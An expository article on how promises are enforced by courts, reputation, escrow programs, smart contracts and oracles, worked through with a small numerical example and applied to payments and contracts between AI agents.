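# Machine-verifiable AI commitments and self-enforcing contracts

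## How promises are enforced by courts and by reputation

A machine-verifiable commitment is a restriction on a party's own later choices that a program can check, so others don't have to trust that party. Such commitments matter most for AI agents, which are software systems built on AI models that act for a person or an organisation (the agent's principal), for example by placing orders or making payments. When one firm's agent hires another's, each side wants some assurance that the other will do what it agreed to. That assurance might come from a program that holds the money, from hardware that certifies which software is running, or from a proof that an agent kept to its rules. Contracts that carry themselves out without a court are closely related.

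Whether machine-verifiable commitments and self-enforcing contracts can replace ordinary contract enforcement depends on what ordinary enforcement does. People have long enforced promises through courts and through reputation. A court can make a party that breaks its promise pay, and a party that wants others to deal with it again has a reason to keep its promises even without a court.

### The commitment problem

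Say a buyer agrees to pay 100 for a job that costs the seller 70 and is worth 130 to the buyer. If both keep the agreement, each gains 30. But if the buyer pays first, the seller can either do the work and earn 30 or do nothing and keep 100. With no court, no conscience and no later dealings, the seller does better by doing nothing. A buyer who expects this won't pay, so the job never happens and the combined gain of 60 is lost. If the seller works first instead, the buyer can take the finished work and keep the 100. Economists call this a commitment problem. The seller would be better off if it were unable to cheat, but it has no way to give up that ability.

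Enforcing a promise requires finding out what happened, judging whether that meets the terms, and imposing a consequence if it doesn't. Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, similarly wrote that a court may have to interpret the contract, determine what the alleged defaulter did, and settle on a remedy. These tasks are distinct, and completing one may not complete the others. MacLeod (2006), in *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts*, imagines a shipment of fresh fruit that arrives on time but in poor condition because the truck's cooling unit failed. The fruit will still sell, at a lower price. Buyer and seller agree on every fact, but they can still disagree about whether the seller broke the contract and what she owes.

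When someone breaks a contract, courts seldom order them to do the work. Fahn, MacLeod and Muehlheusser (2023) explain in *Past and Future Developments in the Economics of Relational Contracts* that the usual remedy is expectation damages, a payment equal to the harm the breach caused. A buyer who has paid 100 for work worth 130 and received nothing can claim 130. A seller who pays that claim loses 30 instead of gaining 30, so a seller who expects to pay it does the work.

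The threat of a lawsuit works only if the buyer will act on it, and MacLeod notes that a buyer with no reputation to protect sues only when the damages exceed the cost of suing. The World Bank's *Doing Business 2020* measured how long a standard commercial dispute took from filing to collection, and how much it cost. It was the last edition before the Bank ended the series over irregularities in its data. In the high-income countries of the OECD, the process took about 590 days on average and cost 21.5 percent of the claim. It took 164 days and cost 25.8 percent in Singapore, and took 1,445 days and cost 31 percent in India. England and Wales have a cheaper track for small claims, but in 2024 these claims still took about 50 weeks on average to reach trial.

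At the OECD average, suing for the 130 dollars at stake in the small job costs about 28 dollars. If the buyer can't recover that cost, the 30 dollars it hoped to gain shrinks to 2. The true cost is higher, because the Bank's standard claim was never below 5,000 dollars and legal costs don't shrink in proportion to the sum in dispute, so hiring a lawyer for a job this small isn't worthwhile.

### Keeping a promise because it pays

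The alternative is to make the seller want to perform. Telser (1980) named this idea in *A Theory of Self-enforcing Agreements*, and Telser's 1987 chapter of the same title opens by strictly defining a self-enforcing agreement as one that lasts only as long as each party believes it is better off continuing the agreement than ending it. The parties themselves judge whether a violation has occurred. The victim's only recourse is to stop dealing, and no third party investigates, decides whether the violation was deliberate, or sets damages.

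So let the buyer come back with the same job every period, and let it leave for good the first time the seller cheats. Write d for the weight the seller puts on each next period compared with the present one. It is a number between 0 and 1, and it covers both impatience and the chance that no next job will come. An honest seller earns 30 now, 30d next time, 30d² after that, and so on, which adds up to 30/(1−d). A cheat earns 100 once. Honesty pays if

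30/(1−d) ≥ 100, that is, if d ≥ 0.7.

A seller who cares about the future almost as much as the present, say at 0.95, but sees only a 60 percent chance of another job has a d of 0.57, and will take the money. A last job that both sides know to be the last is worse still. The seller will cheat on it, so the buyer won't pay for it, so the job before it has no future to protect either, and the reasoning runs all the way back to the start. (People are less ruthless than this. Fahn and colleagues point to experiments going back to the 1950s in which players often cooperate in the early rounds of a game with a known end.)

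Writers on blockchains, the shared ledgers that many computers keep jointly, often use "self-enforcing" for a contract whose terms a program carries out whether or not the parties still want it to. "Self-executing" is the better word for that, and a smart contract is a self-executing contract that is stored and runs on a blockchain. A contract can be self-executing without being self-enforcing. At d = 0.5, Telser's agreement collapses, but a program that already holds the buyer's 100 and releases it only for finished work doesn't depend on future dealings between the parties. The program does need some way to tell whether the work is finished, which Telser's parties judge by looking.

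The calculation above depends on the price of 100 being higher than the seller's cost of 70. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, examined what happens when competition drives the price down to cost. They assumed that every customer learns of any cheating immediately, which favours reputation, but even then reputation isn't enough to keep the seller honest. A seller who charges 70 for work that costs 70 earns nothing by being honest, so it loses nothing if all its future customers leave. Buyers have to pay a premium above cost so that the seller has something to lose.

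In the small job, a seller who charges p earns p−70 each period by being honest, or p once by cheating. The premium is large enough to keep the seller honest when p ≥ 70/d. At d = 0.9, a price of 78 is enough. At d = 0.6, the price must be about 117, and below roughly 0.54 it would have to exceed the 130 that the work is worth to the buyer.

Klein and Leffler also had to explain why new firms don't enter the market and compete away the steady premium that honest sellers earn. They argued that firms compete by spending money on things that are worth little outside the business, such as advertising and a brand name. A firm loses the value of these if it cheats, so they support its promise much as a deposit would.

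The buyer also doesn't have to pay everything in advance. Fahn and colleagues report MacLeod and Malcomson's result that if the two parties can arrange payments between themselves as they like, their separate conditions merge into one about their joint gains. Keep the total price at 100 and let d be 0.6, where full prepayment fails. If the buyer pays 70 at the start and 30 on completion, the seller gets 70 by leaving without doing the work and 75 by doing it, including the value of future trade. Once the buyer has the work, it would save 30 by withholding the final payment but lose later trade worth 45, so both perform. No arrangement of payments works if d is below the same 0.54, because at that point the whole future gain from the relationship, 60 a period, is worth just the 70 that the seller could save today by not doing the work.

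### Law in the background

Macaulay's evidence suggests that businesses rely quite heavily on reputation in practice. He interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms; nearly all of the companies had plants in Wisconsin. Of 12 purchasing agents, only five had ever been in a contract dispute in which lawyers negotiated for both sides, and none had been through a trial. All ten purchasing agents he asked about cancellation expected to be able to cancel an order by paying only the seller's major expenses, though a cancellation is legally a breach. One packaging manufacturer audited its orders from four years in the 1950s and found that between 60 and 75 percent of them had produced no agreement on terms or no binding contract.

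Businesses kept to these deals mostly because they wanted further orders, and partly because buyers and salesmen who had known one another for up to 25 years gossiped. One purchasing agent told Macaulay that you don't read contract clauses at each other "if you ever want to do business again." Buyers could also test most products against a specification, which left little room for honest disagreement about the facts.

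The study is old, and Macaulay warned that its sample might be biased, because machinery makers were heavily represented and food and textile firms were absent. In a later comment in Indisputably's *Stone Soup Mini-Course*, he wrote that many studies of manufacturers and their suppliers have since largely confirmed its findings. Law can still matter when lawsuits are rare. Macaulay observed that the parties' legal position can shape a negotiation even if nobody mentions it, because demanding what both sides concede to be a right is different from begging for a favour.

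In his 1996 article *Why Hold-Ups Occur*, Benjamin Klein explained how court and reputational sanctions work together (a hold-up is an attempt to reopen the terms after the other side has made an investment it cannot recover). His central idea is the self-enforcing range, the circumstances in which the threat of losing future business is enough to keep both sides to their word. Suppose the seller of the small job has a d of 0.8 and the buyer has already paid. Cheating would lose the seller future business worth 120 today, so the seller will do the present job at a loss if its cost jumps from 70 to 110, but will not do it if the cost jumps to 130. If the buyer could also collect 40 in court, the seller would do the job at a cost of up to 160. A small court award can thus make a large difference when reputation already provides most of the enforcement. Klein also saw a danger in using written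 terms that a court can enforce, because they are never complete, and a party can insist on the letter of a clause in circumstances that nobody considered when signing it.

Economists now consider it normal for a contract to rely on both courts and reputation, and Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, says almost all contracts do. He adds that courts consist of people with their own incentives, so at some level all enforcement is self-enforcement. He also distinguishes what both parties can see from what an outside enforcer can see. Economists call the latter verifiable, and only verifiable facts can trigger a court order. An employer who catches a security guard asleep knows what happened, but Fahn and colleagues point out that without a witness, the employer can't make a legally enforceable payment depend on it. In Watson's model of a one-off deal,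 making more facts verifiable can never leave the parties worse off and may leave them better off. This is about as clear a case for machine-checkable evidence as economic theory offers, although the model leaves out the cost of checking.

### Merchants who policed one another

Most sellers deal with many buyers who each seldom return, so one buyer's threat to leave is weak unless the others would leave too. When buyers share news about sellers, d in the calculation above rises, because the next job that counts can then come from any buyer.

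A well-known example of enforcement by reputation is the eleventh-century Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the Muslim Mediterranean who sent goods to agents in distant ports. Those agents could misreport the proceeds or disappear with the cargo. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, Greif (1989) argued that the traders formed a coalition whose members refused to hire anyone who had cheated any one of them. Greif's 2012 reply to his critics, *The Maghribi traders*, returns to the case of Abūn ben Sadaqa of Jerusalem, who was accused of embezzling a Maghribi trader's money. Merchants as far away as Sicily cancelled their dealings with him, and he complained in a letter that nobody had suffered such repudiation.

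Greif argues that a merchant in Sicily has a financial reason to join a boycott of a dishonest agent. An agent whom everyone else shuns has little future income to lose by cheating, so he would need higher pay to stay honest than an agent with a clean record. This argument depends on news travelling well and on agents being easy to replace.

Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie reject Greif's whole account. *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* argues that none of his examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used formal courts to enforce agency agreements, much as European merchants did. Greif answers that he never denied the use of courts, and that all the sources his critics cite contain only four legal disputes over agency in Jewish courts and none in a Muslim one. Edwards and Ogilvie reply that surviving papers can't measure how much the law mattered.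 Their objection is reasonable, because the papers come from the storeroom of one synagogue near Cairo, which may be an unlikely place to find Muslim court records. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, reexamined more than 200 of the merchants' letters and reached a conclusion closer to Greif's. She replaces his coalition with a looser network of tight local clusters and a few traders who linked them, which could still have made reputation effective with little or no help from public courts. It therefore seems fairly clear that reputation mattered among these traders, though it is doubtful that they formed a closed coalition.

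In a larger market, nobody can know everyone's history. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) proposed that private judges solved this problem at the Champagne fairs, the hub of European trade in the thirteenth century, by keeping records. A merchant could then consult the judge instead of following gossip from across the continent. Merchants still needed a reason to deal honestly, shun violators, find out about a partner's past, give evidence against cheats and pay a judge's award. Milgrom and colleagues stress that each of these may be a burden to the individual merchant.

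This account has held up well as theory, but its history is in doubt. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) find that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs. Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne fairs lessons for development* (2015) makes the objection most bluntly, stating that there were no private judges and that a dedicated public court operated throughout each fair. The fairs therefore don't prove that a register of good and bad traders is enough without a state.

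The best-documented private system is a modern one, the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which Bernstein (1992) described in *Opting Out of the Legal System*. The club then had 2,000 members and required them to bring their disputes to its own arbitrators. It performs all three tasks of enforcement. To establish the facts, an employee weighs the stone and issues a slip, which the arbitrators treat as definitive evidence that the sale took place. The arbitrators judge by trade custom and give no reasons. If a member hasn't paid an award within ten working days, the club posts his picture in its rooms and tells the other diamond exchanges in a worldwide federation of twenty. Members file about 150 complaints a year, and most settle before judgment. Bernstein gives two estimates of how many settle, which don't quite match. One is 85 percent in conciliation alone, and the other is all but thirty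 to forty cases.

This system depends on strict membership rules. An applicant must have spent two years in the trade and let the club display his picture for ten days so that members can object. New members then serve two years of probation. Someone who trades for a company gets no limited liability, and a bankrupt member must arrange to repay his debts in full. Still, the club has never been entirely independent of the state, because the winner of an arbitration can have a New York court confirm the award. The club mostly suspends offenders instead of expelling them, since an expelled dealer has nothing left to lose.

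Richman (2017) reports in *An Autopsy of Cooperation* that trust among diamond merchants has eroded in recent years, along with their confidence in the industry's arbitration. Outright fraud can still be prosecuted as a crime. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York diamond dealer indicted in scheme to swindle dealers of $460,000*, describes a dealer accused of keeping other dealers' stones and returning lab-grown substitutes.

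### When the seller is an AI agent

All of these systems rely on cheats remaining recognisable. Klein and Leffler assume in a footnote that a firm abandoned by its customers cannot start again in the same industry under a new name. That is nearly true of a diamond dealer with his picture on the wall. But an AI agent can get a new account within minutes, and its principal can run a thousand copies under different names.

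If a new name is free and buyers treat newcomers like anyone else, the seller of the small job can take 100 by cheating every period, and no value of d makes it honest. A new name might instead cost the seller something, either a fee or the income lost to low-paid work while buyers decide whether to trust it. Cheating then gains the seller 70 today but costs it the price of a new name next period, so honesty requires that price to be at least 70/d, or about 78 when d is 0.9. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that cooperation can survive cheap names if all newcomers, including honest ones, accept poor treatment at first. In their model, no other arrangement does significantly better.

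Copying causes a separate problem, even if names are permanent. A human contractor can cheat only as many customers at once as they can plausibly take on. At d = 0.9 an honest record in the small job is worth 300, so a seller that normally takes one job at a time gains by cheating if it can collect payment for four jobs together and vanish. Klein and Leffler recognized this problem but thought it harmless. At an interest rate of 5 percent, their premium fails to deter cheating only if a cheating firm can expand its output about twentyfold. That would be hard for a factory, but software may be able to do it by running more copies on computers rented for an afternoon.

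The seller behind a name can also change. A principal may put a cheaper model behind an account with an excellent record, leaving the buyer to rely on the history of a program that no longer does the work. But if a buyer could tell exactly which program it was dealing with, one copy's conduct would be evidence about all the others, which no human trader has ever been able to offer. Experiments have begun to measure how AI agents respond to reputation, but the calculations here assume a seller that responds to it perfectly.

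Damages of 130 deter a seller only if it has 130 to lose. An agent may own nothing except what its principal has put in its account, and it has no trade to be banned from and no neighbours to face. Courts and reputation can still deter the principal if the buyer knows who it is and it has assets or a reputation to lose. If the principal is anonymous, or is a shell company with an empty account, whatever the seller would forfeit for cheating has to be set aside before the buyer pays.

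## Escrow, deposits and automatic payment

A program can hold a deposit that a seller would lose by cheating, or a buyer's payment, and release it when the work is done. Nick Szabo, a programmer and legal scholar, proposed such arrangements long before blockchains existed. *Smart Contracts* (Szabo, 1994) defined a smart contract as "a computerized transaction protocol that executes the terms of a contract." Szabo hoped that these protocols would reduce fraud, enforcement costs and the need for trusted intermediaries. One of his examples was a car bought on credit. If the owner stopped paying, the car's lock would give the bank control of the keys, though preferably not while the car was being driven at high speed.

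In a 1996 essay also titled *Smart Contracts*, Szabo described the vending machine as a forerunner of the idea and proposed extending it to any valuable property that people control by digital means. A vending machine releases a drink only after receiving coins, so its owner doesn't need to trust the customer. Robbing it is unprofitable as long as breaking in costs more than the till contains. The customer has less protection, because if the machine takes a coin and releases nothing, the customer has to find the owner, who has the keys. A blockchain makes it possible to build a machine that nobody has the keys to.

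### How a blockchain runs a contract

Suppose the buyer and seller of the small job use Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for contract programs. One of them publishes the program's code on the blockchain, where both can read it and neither can change it unless the code allows changes. The buyer then sends 100 to the program's address. After that, the money can move only according to the code. The seller can check that the money is there before starting work.

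Next, someone has to send the program a signed message reporting that the condition for payment has been met. According to the documentation for Solidity, the usual language for these programs, contracts "cannot activate themselves," so someone has to request even a refund after a missed deadline. The computers in the network then run the same code on the same message and check that they get the same result. Each has its own copy of the ledger, which *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* contrasts with a single set of paper records in city hall. If the result is that payment is due, the ledger records the 100 as the seller's. On Ethereum the payment normally becomes final within about 15 minutes. After that no bank can reverse it, though a court can still order the seller to pay the money back.

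### Work that a program can check

This arrangement works best when the program can test the work itself. Suppose a buyer wants a delivery timetable that satisfies a long list of constraints, which is hard to find but easy to check. The program pays 100 for any timetable that passes the test before the deadline, and otherwise lets the buyer take the money back. A seller who does the work earns 30, and a seller who does nothing earns nothing. Under full prepayment without a court, a seller needed a d of at least 0.7 to stay honest, but here even a seller with a d of zero does the work. This holds even if the seller is using a new name or running a thousand copies of itself.

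Messages to a blockchain are usually public before the network processes them, so a rival could copy the timetable and claim the 100 first. *Escrow protocols for cryptocurrencies* (Goldfeder, Bonneau and colleagues, 2017) describes a solution that Gregory Maxwell proposed in 2011. The seller sends the buyer an encrypted answer with a proof that it is correct, and can collect the payment only by revealing the key that decrypts the answer. In a public demonstration in 2016, a buyer used this method to pay bitcoins for a completed Sudoku puzzle.

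Deposits can also make the sale of an ordinary digital file safe. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) presents a contract in which both sides put down a deposit and get it back only if the trade succeeds. With large enough deposits, honesty is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning the only plan in which each party's choice at every step is its best response to what the other will do next. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) reports this result but expresses doubt that the same security is achievable for goods that aren't digital.

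### Work that only the buyer can see

Most jobs produce something that a program can't inspect, such as a repaired roof or a well-written report. The Solidity documentation gives an example contract for this case, the safe remote purchase, and Vyper's *Safe Remote Purchases* adapts it for another contract language. Each side locks twice the price, so for a job priced at 100 the program holds 400. It keeps the full amount until the buyer confirms that the work has arrived, then returns 100 to the buyer and pays the seller 300, which is the seller's deposit plus the price.

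| What happens | Buyer's gain or loss | Seller's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Seller does the work, buyer confirms | +30 | +30 |
| Seller does the work, buyer never confirms | −70 | −270 |
| Seller does nothing, buyer confirms anyway | −100 | +100 |
| Seller does nothing, buyer never confirms | −200 | −200 |

Once the work has arrived, the buyer does better by confirming, because confirming brings back 100. A seller who expects the buyer to confirm only finished work will do the work, because spending 70 on it turns a loss of 200 into a gain of 30.

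But confirming also saves the buyer 100 when the seller has done nothing. A seller who can convince the buyer that the work will never come can therefore expect the buyer to confirm anyway. The buyer can also threaten the seller by refusing, after receiving the work, to confirm unless the seller privately pays it 150. Carrying out that threat would cost the buyer 100 and the seller 300.

Proving that the code is correct doesn't ensure that the buyer will confirm delivery. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021), which covers contract programs whose properties a computer can prove, includes nearly the same escrow. It notes that a buyer who has received the goods may choose not to confirm it, but assumes that this won't happen and doesn't analyze the game theory.

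*Irrationality, Extortion, or Trusted Third-parties* (Goharshady, 2021) analyzes the game theory of a similar design called BitHalo. At a price of 100, the buyer locks 200 and the seller locks 100, and after the deadline each tells the program whether the goods arrived. If they agree, the program pays out accordingly, and if they disagree, it destroys all 300. On a blockchain, one answer arrives first and the other party can read it, so a seller who has sent nothing can rush to answer "delivered." The buyer then loses 100 by going along with the lie and 200 by telling the truth. A buyer who has the goods can likewise cheat the seller by answering "not delivered" first. Supporters argued that both parties would tell the truth because each would expect the other to, which might work if they answered at the same moment.

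Keeping both answers secret until both are in doesn't solve the problem, because a cheating seller wants the buyer to know its answer. Secrecy works in sealed-bid auctions on blockchains because bidders want to hide their bids. Goharshady shows that even if the escrow program punishes anyone who leaks an answer, the seller can lock 1,000 in a second program that returns it only if the seller's secret answer turns out to be "delivered." The buyer sees this and concludes that the seller has already lied. Goharshady extends the trick to every escrow for physical goods that involves only the two parties, provided that both care only about their own money and the blockchain can run any program. The buyer can't use the same device to commit itself to answering truthfully, because no program can check whether the goods arrived.

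The proof is convincing, but it makes a strong assumption about the buyer. Many people would give up 100 to stop a thief from profiting, and a seller who tried to extort such a buyer would lose its deposit. A principal could also build an agent that never confirms work it hasn't received, which would deter extortion if sellers could verify how the agent was built.

The usual way to settle escrow disputes is to bring in a third party. Goharshady notes that Ethereum users choose escrows with a third party more often than the two-party kind, presumably because they want a human to decide. The third party doesn't have to hold the money. In one scheme that Goldfeder and colleagues analyse, any two of three signatures (the buyer's, the seller's and a mediator's) can release the payment. The mediator acts only if the buyer and seller disagree, and then signs with whichever side it believes. It can't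 take the money for itself, but it can side with a friend or refuse to sign until somebody bribes it.

Goldfeder and colleagues discourage a mediator from refusing to act by making it lock a deposit equal to the price. To get the deposit back, the mediator needs a secret number that the buyer and seller share. The number becomes public only when one of them collects the escrowed money, so a mediator who stalls leaves its own deposit locked. No mechanism of this kind can stop a mediator from conspiring with one of the parties, because any mediator able to settle a dispute can also settle it dishonestly. Choosing several mediators and requiring a majority to agree makes such collusion harder.

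### Loans backed by collateral

The largest working use of automatic enforcement is lending. On lending programs such as Aave, a borrower locks up cryptocurrency worth more than the loan, and the program allows others to sell it if its value falls too far. Borrowers owed such programs about $40 billion in autumn 2025, according to the crypto firm Galaxy. People who own more than they borrow may still want a loan because it gives them dollars to spend without selling an asset they expect to rise in value.

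In early 2020, Maker, one of the oldest of these systems, required borrowers to lock up at least $150 of ether, Ethereum's currency, for every $100 they borrowed. If a borrower locked up $200 of ether to borrow $100, and the price of ether then fell by more than a quarter, anyone could trigger an auction of the collateral. The auction was meant to raise the $100 plus a $13 penalty and return the rest of the ether, worth about $37, to the borrower. The lender didn't need to know the borrower's name or send a debt collector. But the system depended on an oracle, a source of data from outside the blockchain, for the price of ether.

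On 12 March 2020 the price of ether fell by more than 40 percent in a day. So many people tried to trade at once that the network clogged and fees soared, and many of the automated bidders that normally competed in Maker's auctions couldn't get their bids through. A few bidders noticed that they had no competition and won about 8 million dollars of ether with bids of zero. Borrowers who had expected their surplus collateral back got none, and Maker was left several million dollars short, which it covered by issuing and selling new tokens. The auction code ran as written, but its developers had assumed that bidders would compete.

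Episodes like this are a smaller limitation than the terms of the loan. The program can do without trust in the borrower only because it already holds something worth more than the debt. A seller who needs 70 to start the small job would have to own at least 105 of ether to borrow it on Maker's terms. A bank can lend to someone with no savings because it can investigate their income and sue them later. An anonymous borrower with no collateral has no reason to repay a program. (Some programs do offer flash loans without collateral, but the borrower must repay within the same transaction, or the network cancels the whole transaction as though the loan had never happened.)

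The double deposit has the same limitation. A seller needs 200 to earn 30, and a buyer needs 200 for a job that costs 100. Locking up 200 for a month at 12 percent annual interest costs only about 2, so the deposit is cheap for those who can afford it. A skilled new seller without the money cannot take part, but under Telser's kind of agreement could start with small jobs and build up a record.

### Escrow for AI agents

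AI agents can already pay one another, but the best-known payment protocols don't hold the money until the work is done. With x402, which the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025, a website can answer an agent's request with a price, and the agent responds with a signed payment. An agent that sends 100 over x402 for the small job has paid in advance. AP2, which Google and its partners introduced the same year, gives sellers signed evidence of what a principal has authorised its agent to buy. This evidence shows that the buyer agreed to pay, but it doesn't help establish whether the seller did the work.

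Two companies say their software lets AI agents make contracts as well as payments. In 2026 Unchained, a crypto news outlet, reported on an announcement by ClawBank, which sets up companies and bank accounts for agents, and Shodai, which turns agreements into programs. The companies said that two incorporated agents negotiated a price, a deadline and terms of acceptance for a logo, signed the contract through an ordinary e-signature service, and linked it to a smart contract with a single milestone. ClawBank's founder said the agents had been told only to find another legal entity and buy or sell something. Both agents were ClawBank's own, so the deal is weak evidence of how such a contract would work between parties with reason to distrust each other.

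Two Internet-Drafts from 2026 propose adding escrow to agent payments. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Each of these two has a single author, and neither is a standard. *VCAP* (Stone, 2026) assigns the roles of requester, provider, marketplace and verifier. The marketplace holds the requester's money, and the verifier, which may be a program, an AI judge or a person, returns a signed pass or fail. A pass releases the money to the provider, and a fail refunds it. If no answer comes within a set time, by default 30 minutes, the money stays in escrow and a human decides.

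VCAP doesn't require a deposit from the provider, and it has no challenge window, a period after the verdict in which others can contest it. It also lets the provider mark a delivery for automatic approval, which skips the automated check and relies on the provider's word. A marketplace that honoured this setting without the requester's consent would defeat the purpose of the escrow.

*PACT* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a more elaborate, experimental system. A facilitator holds the buyer's payment, a deposit from the seller (the bond) and a separate fund to pay for checking. The contract moves from proposed to funded once both sides have signed, and to delivered once the seller submits the work. An independent verifier then runs a test that the parties fixed in advance. If the work passes, the facilitator pays the seller but holds the bond for a challenge period (an hour in the draft's example),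 during which anyone can submit evidence that the work fails the test. If the seller misses the deadline, the contract counts as abandoned and the buyer gets the payment back.

The draft also calculates how large the bond must be. Write P for the price, B for the bond, C for the seller's cost and q for the probability that the system catches a cheat in time. If the seller receives nothing before the check, honest work earns P − C, while cheating earns P when it succeeds and costs B when it fails. Honesty pays if

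q(P + B) ≥ C.

With a bond of 10, the seller of the small job stays honest if the system catches at least 64 percent of cheats. The facilitator can't see that the seller's cost is 70, however, so the draft uses the price instead, which gives a stricter rule:

B ≥ P(1 − q)/q.

Under this rule, a bond of 10 percent of the price is enough only if the system catches about 91 percent of cheats. If it catches half, the bond must equal the full price, so unreliable checking brings back the problem of the seller with no money.

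By default, PACT checks every delivery before paying, and the draft sets q at 1 in this case. That is too generous, because the test itself can be bad even if the verifier runs it correctly. Sharma gives the example of a data job where the test measures only the share of returned rows that are correct. A seller could pass by returning only one row out of millions, as long as that row is correct. The challenge window does little to make up for such a mistake, because the seller already has the payment and only the bond can be recovered. In the draft's example, the bond is 18 and the price is 180. A seller who is about to lose a challenge can also pay the person who found the fraud to keep quiet, and Sharma concedes that the draft makes this more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

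PACT defines its escrow as an extension of x402, a protocol that only moves money, so the escrow needs a facilitator to hold the funds. Sharma knew of no buyers, sellers or facilitators exchanging messages through PACT when publishing the September draft. A facilitator would hold the payment, the bond and the checking fund for every contract it handled, and Sharma acknowledges in the draft that nothing in the protocol stops it from keeping them. The theft would leave signed evidence, which the victims could take to a court or show to other customers.

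## How a contract program learns whether the work was done

A program that holds the buyer's 100 can act only on information that someone supplies. If it receives a false report that the seller delivered, it pays the seller just as it would after a true one. Blockchain developers call this the oracle problem. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) traces it to the need for every computer in the network to get the same result. A website might give different computers different answers, so the program can't look anything up there, and someone has to put the answer on the ledger first.

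### What a program can know

Some facts are digital from the start. A program can check whether a payment arrived on its own blockchain and whether a timetable meets a list of constraints. If a software test is too big to run on the blockchain, someone has to run it elsewhere and report the result, but anyone who doubts the report can rerun the test.

Other facts have to be measured with an instrument. In MacLeod's example of the fruit that arrived in poor condition, a thermometer in the truck could have sent signed readings to the contract. The signature shows which thermometer took the readings, but someone could have moved that thermometer into a working refrigerator. Even with accurate readings from the truck, someone would still have to judge whether fruit in that condition was good enough.

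Checking the end result can also miss part of what the buyer asked for. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examines AI agents handling customer service for a simulated shop. GPT-5 succeeded in 79 percent of the tasks by the usual measure, but in 58 percent when success also required following the proper procedure. A contract that checked only the outcome would have paid for the other 21 percent too, even though the agent had not followed the procedure.

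Economists call a fact observable if both parties can see it and verifiable if an outside enforcer can establish it too, so which facts are verifiable depends on the enforcer. A buyer and a seller may both know that a report is shoddy, while the program can check only that a file arrived on time. A program can verify far fewer facts than a court because it can't hear witnesses or send an expert to look at a roof. An oracle makes more facts verifiable by bringing in somebody who can look. Real oracles are right only some of the time, although economic models usually treat a fact as either verifiable or not. How often the oracle is right determines how large a deposit the seller has to put down.

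### Price feeds and challenged claims

Contract programs usually get prices by asking many people and taking the middle answer. Chainlink, the largest supplier of such data, has several operators look up a price independently and then combines their reports. If five operators report 100, 101, 101, 102 and 900, the median is 101, while the average is about 261. Moving the median far would require a majority of the operators to lie. The method gives no protection when the source is wrong. Someone who pushes up the price in a thinly traded market for a few minutes can get honest operators to report the inflated price. Kota cites a count of 41 oracle manipulation attacks in 2022, which cost blockchain finance programs more than $400 million. The method also requires a published number that many people can look up separately, so it doesn't work for questions such as whether a roof still leaks.

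UMA, another oracle system, handles questions written in ordinary language by treating a claim as true unless someone stakes money to dispute it. Its best-known user is Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Under Polymarket's rules, a proposer names the winning outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. Anyone then has two hours to dispute it. If nobody does, the market pays out and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. After a dispute, a new round of proposals begins, and if someone disputes the new proposal, the holders of UMA's token vote. They submit sealed votes and reveal them later so they can't copy one another. Those who voted for the losing answer forfeit part of their stake. According to Kota, a vote takes two to four days, but only about 1.5 percent of proposals are disputed.

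According to the documentation, anyone can propose an outcome. The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* describes a change that would let only approved accounts propose outcomes, because inexperienced users kept proposing them too early. Anyone could still dispute a proposal.

A large bond can deter buyers from disputing false claims. Suppose a seller falsely reported finishing the small job, and the buyer had to stake 750 to dispute the claim and save 100. Ignoring any reward for winning, the dispute would be worthwhile only if the buyer were at least 88 percent sure of winning the vote, so a seller could profit from repeated false claims. A much smaller bond would fix this, but it would also make it cheap to hold up honest sellers with baseless disputes.

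### Who decides a disputed bet

The hardest cases for voters have mostly been about what words mean. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would appear in a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Everyone could see what he was wearing, but some traders said that an outfit without a tie or a matching jacket and trousers was not a suit. Trading in the market had exceeded $200 million. Traders proposed and disputed both answers, and UMA's token holders voted "No." Some of the losers complained of manipulation, which UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied.

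In June 2026 the token holders ruled on whether Strategy, a company known for its large bitcoin holdings, had sold any bitcoin by the end of May. The Defiant (2026) put the sum in dispute at $85 million. *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (The Block, 2026) reports that "No" won with 98.6 percent of the voting power and that many traders were furious. The same month, a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement met the contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*).

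The 98.6 percent margin is weaker evidence than it looks, because UMA penalises voters who end up in the minority. Anyone who expects "No" to win therefore has a reason to vote "No", whatever they believe.

A *Wall Street Journal* investigation from May 2026, summarised by The Defiant, found that in most disputed Polymarket markets the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes. At least 60 percent of active voters could be linked to Polymarket accounts, and in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had bet on the answer. UMA's designers intended buying control of the vote to cost more than an attacker could gain from it. That does little to deter people who already hold the tokens, although they would also lose money if a scandal made the tokens worthless.

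### Paid juries

Kleros, which began operating on Ethereum in 2018, draws a separate jury for each case. People who want to serve lock up Kleros's own token, and the program picks jurors at random, with better odds for those who lock up more. The buyer and seller submit evidence, and the jurors, often three, vote. Those in the majority share the fee and collect tokens from those in the minority. A losing party can appeal by paying for a larger jury, with seven jurors after three and fifteen after seven.

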